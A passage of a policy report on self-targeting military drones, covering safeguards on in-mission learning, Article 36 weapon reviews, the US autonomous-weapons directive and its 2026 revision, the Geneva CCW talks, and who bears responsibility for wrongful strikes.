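The drone could also log the changes it would make and wait for a person to approve them. Nobody can judge a list of a million altered numbers, so the log should show their effects, such as pictures of the last 20 vehicles whose labels would change. A person could then see, for example, that 15 of them are pipe trucks. Without a radio link, the log is lost if the drone explodes, and otherwise approval has to wait until the drone returns, which turns the process into ordinary retraining.

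Musandu's rule is that a weapon's own learning may only inspect or restrain attacks, but he also allows it to learn while assessing the damage after a strike. This is risky if the assessment feeds back into targeting, because a wrong record of what the drone destroyed can produce a score that rewards bad attacks.

Engineers could build the rule that learning may only tighten the criteria for attack by carrying two copies of the network, one frozen and one that adapts. With scores $s$ and a threshold $t$, the drone may attack an object only if

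$$s_{\text{frozen}} \ge t \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{adapted}} \ge t$$

Even if the adapted copy drifts badly, it can't make the drone attack an object that the frozen copy would reject. But adaptation no longer helps the drone find targets, so the drone has to hold fire if only the adapted copy recognises a tank in fog.

Even this rule doesn't guarantee fewer wrong attacks over a whole mission. Suppose a single-use drone comes to a real tank, and a mile further on is a pipe truck that both copies mistake for a launcher. A drone running only the frozen copy would have attacked the tank. If the adapted copy wrongly rejects the tank, the drone flies on and hits the truck. Planners can prevent this by making the drone end its search once the adapted copy cancels an attack, then return or go to a safe disposal point.

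## What do law and policy require, and who answers for a wrong attack?

Even a drone that people retrain only between missions fits poorly into states' legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States conduct their own reviews and do not have to publish them. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its Department of Defense requires legal reviews when it buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

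A rifle that passes its review will work in much the same way ten years later. For a self-targeting drone, reviewers need to know how often the software mistakes civilian objects for targets, and retraining can change that. If a review takes 12 weeks and engineers update the software every week, by the end of the review the drones will be running a version 12 updates newer than the one the lawyers examined. Article 36 covers a "new weapon", but the treaty does not specify whether a drone with a retrained network is one.

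Lawyers could approve a drone for stated conditions and review it again only when an update breaks one of them. Governments have not agreed on anything like this. France and the United States said the review of modified weapons needs more work, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Turkey, which is also outside the protocol, insisted during the talks that each state should review weapons according to its own obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

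### Human judgment in American policy

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the standard does not require constant control. American diplomats explained in 2016 that they had deliberately left the standard vague because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon operates.

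Some flexibility is reasonable. A crew defending a ship against a missile has seconds to react and may have no civilians nearby, while a drone searching a town for trucks may pass hundreds of civilian vehicles. But a standard as vague as "appropriate judgment" is hard to breach. A commander could claim to have met it by approving each target, or by approving a target class and a map the night before.

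Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it. Before it enters service, the vice chairman and the policy under secretary must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The exemptions include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking equipment. A self-targeting attack drone would normally need both approvals.

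The directive also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it gives no figures. With a published figure, such as at most 1 wrong attack in 1,000, officials and investigators could check a weapon against it.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, and no later release is publicly known, so outsiders can't tell what the new version changes on testing or human judgment.

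According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to make sure that the systems they field are robust and controllable. These aims could conflict, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting both.

Senator Ruben Gallego worried that speed would take priority over safety. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and which staff worked on preventing civilian harm. The Pentagon had already cut several of the teams responsible for that work by roughly 90%.

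Gallego's most interesting argument is a military one, that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded drone into killing civilians in a host country so that the country's government restricts American bases or flights. If he is right, cutting tests to get drones into service sooner could make the United States lose the bases it needs to use them.

Bloomberg reported the same month that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. According to the report, which NDTV carried, officials approved the new version in April but did not publish it. A chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that fast wars may require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war and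 the rules of engagement.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, because a chapter about the future does not authorise any weapon. But human monitoring requires a radio link, so it would not work for the jammed drones that most need autonomy. The Pentagon is also preparing to use many more drones. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

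*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of target selection data and logic. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version covers many of the same issues but leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon.

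The Senate's list improves on "appropriate levels" because an inspector can check whether a record or a manual control exists. But a self-targeting drone without a radio link could hardly meet the supervision requirement, so Congress would have to clarify whether it means to allow such drones. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

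### What states agreed in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. After three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on the night of 4–5 September 2026 on a non-binding text that sets out elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons.

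It requires human control and judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law of war, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told states that its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

Much was cut from the text in the last hours of the UN talks. The United States and Russia insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or the design and development of weapons. The Washington Post, as relayed by IANS, reported that the two delegations also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. France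 said the group still had to discuss limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission parameters. An earlier draft had included such limits.

| Subject | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human control and judgment | Kept |
| Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Kept |
| Understanding the weapon's anticipated effects | Kept |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Removed |
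| Human review of targets identified by AI | Reportedly removed |
| Limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters | Left for later |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Left for later |

Removing "predictable" from the draft may matter less than it seems, because a commander can't understand a weapon's anticipated effects unless they are fairly predictable. Before the final cuts, the ICRC (2026) read the draft similarly, linking the paragraph on predictability and traceability to a separate ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Losing traceability matters more, since nothing in the published summaries replaces it.

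The requirement to review targets would have been the strictest if it applied to each target. Nobody can review a target that a jammed drone finds by itself, so the requirement would have effectively banned such drones, which the text otherwise regulates. The drafters may have meant something narrower, such as a review of target lists before launch.

The final text's treatment of mission limits is also unclear. The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. According to In den Bosch, the final text specifies how people exercise control, but Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on that subject.

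In den Bosch recorded that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. Just Security describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, although in practice an operator has approved each target. Such a drone would probably count as an autonomous weapon under this definition. Under the American directive, the test is instead whether the weapon has a mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. The capability test is harder to evade, because soldiers may be able to turn a last-mile drone into a self-targeting one by changing its software.

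### Why states disagree about a treaty

Some delegations at the November 2026 review conference objected to the word "negotiate", so the experts' new two-year mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding.

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Both governments had objected in 2025 to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Russia called the phrase subjective, and the United States said it was a new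 term that states interpret differently and the law of war does not require. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the two governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law places duties on states and people, and that this leaves gaps when a machine selects the target (Al-Monitor, 2026). Austria fears that many national interpretations would weaken the law, and says that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate won't resolve the remaining issues. Anews reported that more than 95 countries supported a treaty during the conference, and that in October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

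Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays a Guardian report. France may have been more flexible, since its delegate had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately delayed the talks, while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept.

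The American objection to vague terms is reasonable, but it is a better reason to define them than to avoid a treaty, especially as the American term "appropriate levels" is just as vague. The claim that existing law is enough is only partly right. Deliberately attacking a civilian bus is already illegal, whatever selects the target. But a treaty could also set an acceptable error rate, require a record of how the weapon selected its target, and settle whether a retrained drone needs another review, none of which existing law does.

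The ICRC proposes stricter rules, including bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly. In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommended restricting the remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A drone could then attack tanks but not pickups, excavators or propane tanks, whose status depends on their use. This would remove the errors that better recognition can't fix, but it would not protect a bus that the software labels "tank". An army facing assaults by soldiers in civilian vehicles would also lose a useful weapon.

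If the experts fail to agree, supporters of a treaty could negotiate in the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Governments did something similar in 1997, when they agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines outside the UN. Most countries joined it, but the United States and Russia did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise be strict but not bind some of the countries that build the most of these weapons.

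### Who is responsible for a misclassification?

Suppose a self-targeting drone misclassifies a truck full of pipes as a rocket launcher and kills its driver. The operator launched the drone inside the approved area and never saw the truck. He is at fault if he ignored the mission limits or knew that somebody had fitted an untested camera. If he followed his training, he is hard to blame. With last-mile autonomy, he would have chosen the truck himself, and a court could judge his mistake like any other soldier's.

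The commander decided to use the drone and approved its target class, area and time window. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. That doctrine is hard to apply to a drone, which cannot commit a crime, but the commander can still be questioned about his own decision to use it. The American directive requires commanders to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and approval, so one who sent a drone tested only in the desert to search a snowy town would have to justify that decision.

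Even a careful commander's responsibility can be unclear. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones would have to search for them one by one. If the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the formation as a target is responsible. The commander could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating before launch what the drones should do if the formation breaks up.

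The developer may have known that the software had no class for trucks loaded with pipes. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* can protect military contractors from claims over faulty designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of. The duty to warn gives developers a reason to disclose error rates. The defense is harder to apply to a neural network because nobody specifies which patterns of pixels it should classify as a rocket launcher.

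Developers also have limited control over their products after a sale. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang reports that the Pentagon later took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or modify, without prior approval, an AI system that American forces depend on. That protects soldiers from losing a tool in battle, but it also means a developer can't correct a dangerous error without approval. Once the developer has reported the error, the officials who keep using the software bear most of the responsibility.

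The state is, in principle, the easiest to hold responsible. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. The driver's family would have to prove a violation, but not which officer or engineer made the mistake. An honest error made after every feasible precaution may not be a violation.

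The draft that states discussed in March recognised that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026). The September text also includes measures on responsibility, but France listed how to implement them in practice among the open questions.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for such a gap in 2007. In his view, it is fair to hold someone responsible for a death only if that person could control or foresee what caused it. If a weapon is autonomous enough, its programmers can't predict its choices, its commander doesn't make them, and punishing the machine is meaningless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong because nobody could fairly answer for the deaths they cause. In the pipe truck example, nobody intended to kill the driver or foresaw that the software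 would misread that particular truck.

A wrong attack follows from somebody's decision to use a weapon with a known error rate. If that rate is 2%, an officer who approves a single launch takes a small risk. An official who approves 200 launches can expect about 4 wrong attacks and, if the errors are independent, faces a 98% chance of at least one. That official knows that somebody will almost certainly die in a wrong attack, even without knowing who.

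This reply is convincing for the drones described in this report, whose error rates people can measure before launch. It also suggests that responsibility increases with rank, because the people who approve large numbers of attacks can foresee the errors best. Foreseeing errors does not make them criminals, since the law allows some foreseeable civilian deaths, and artillery commanders also know that some shells will go astray. But they have to justify the expected errors, for instance by showing that no available alternative would have harmed fewer civilians.

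Criminal law leaves a gap because international courts generally punish attacks on civilians only if the attacker intended them. Some have also accepted recklessness, meaning that the attacker knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. An official who sent out 200 drones with a known error rate of 40% might be reckless. At a rate of 2%, a conviction would be unlikely even if four of the drones killed civilians.

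If only known error rates count, the reply also gives officials an incentive to avoid responsibility by not measuring them. The duty must therefore include measurement. Three successful test flights do not show that a drone is safe, and ignorance of its error rate should count against anyone who approves it on that basis.

### Proving who or what chose the target

Assigning responsibility requires evidence that often exists only on the drone. After a wrong attack, investigators need to know whether a person picked the target, whether the software switched to another one, and which software version was running. The crater looks the same in every case, so without that evidence an army could blame the software for a deliberate attack on a bus, or blame a dead operator for a software error. Even when investigators can read the drone's computer, the data may not settle the matter, as the conflicting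 accounts of the Zaporizhzhia strike show.

Armies could keep much of the evidence on the ground, where an explosion would not destroy it. Before each launch, they could save the mission file, the software version and the name of the person who approved the attack. These records would show what people had authorised, though not what the camera recorded in the final seconds. If the permitted target classes included propane tanks, investigators could ask who added that class without knowing which tank the software selected.

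Someone independent must also be able to examine the records, because otherwise the state accused of a wrong attack decides what evidence others may see. The American directive requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, but these personnel need not include anyone outside the military. In Geneva, Turkey stated that nothing in the September text should require states to share source code or training data. Governments have a legitimate reason to keep code secret, because an enemy could use it to design better decoys. A court or an international inspector could examine the records under secrecy rules, as some courts already do with intelligence files.
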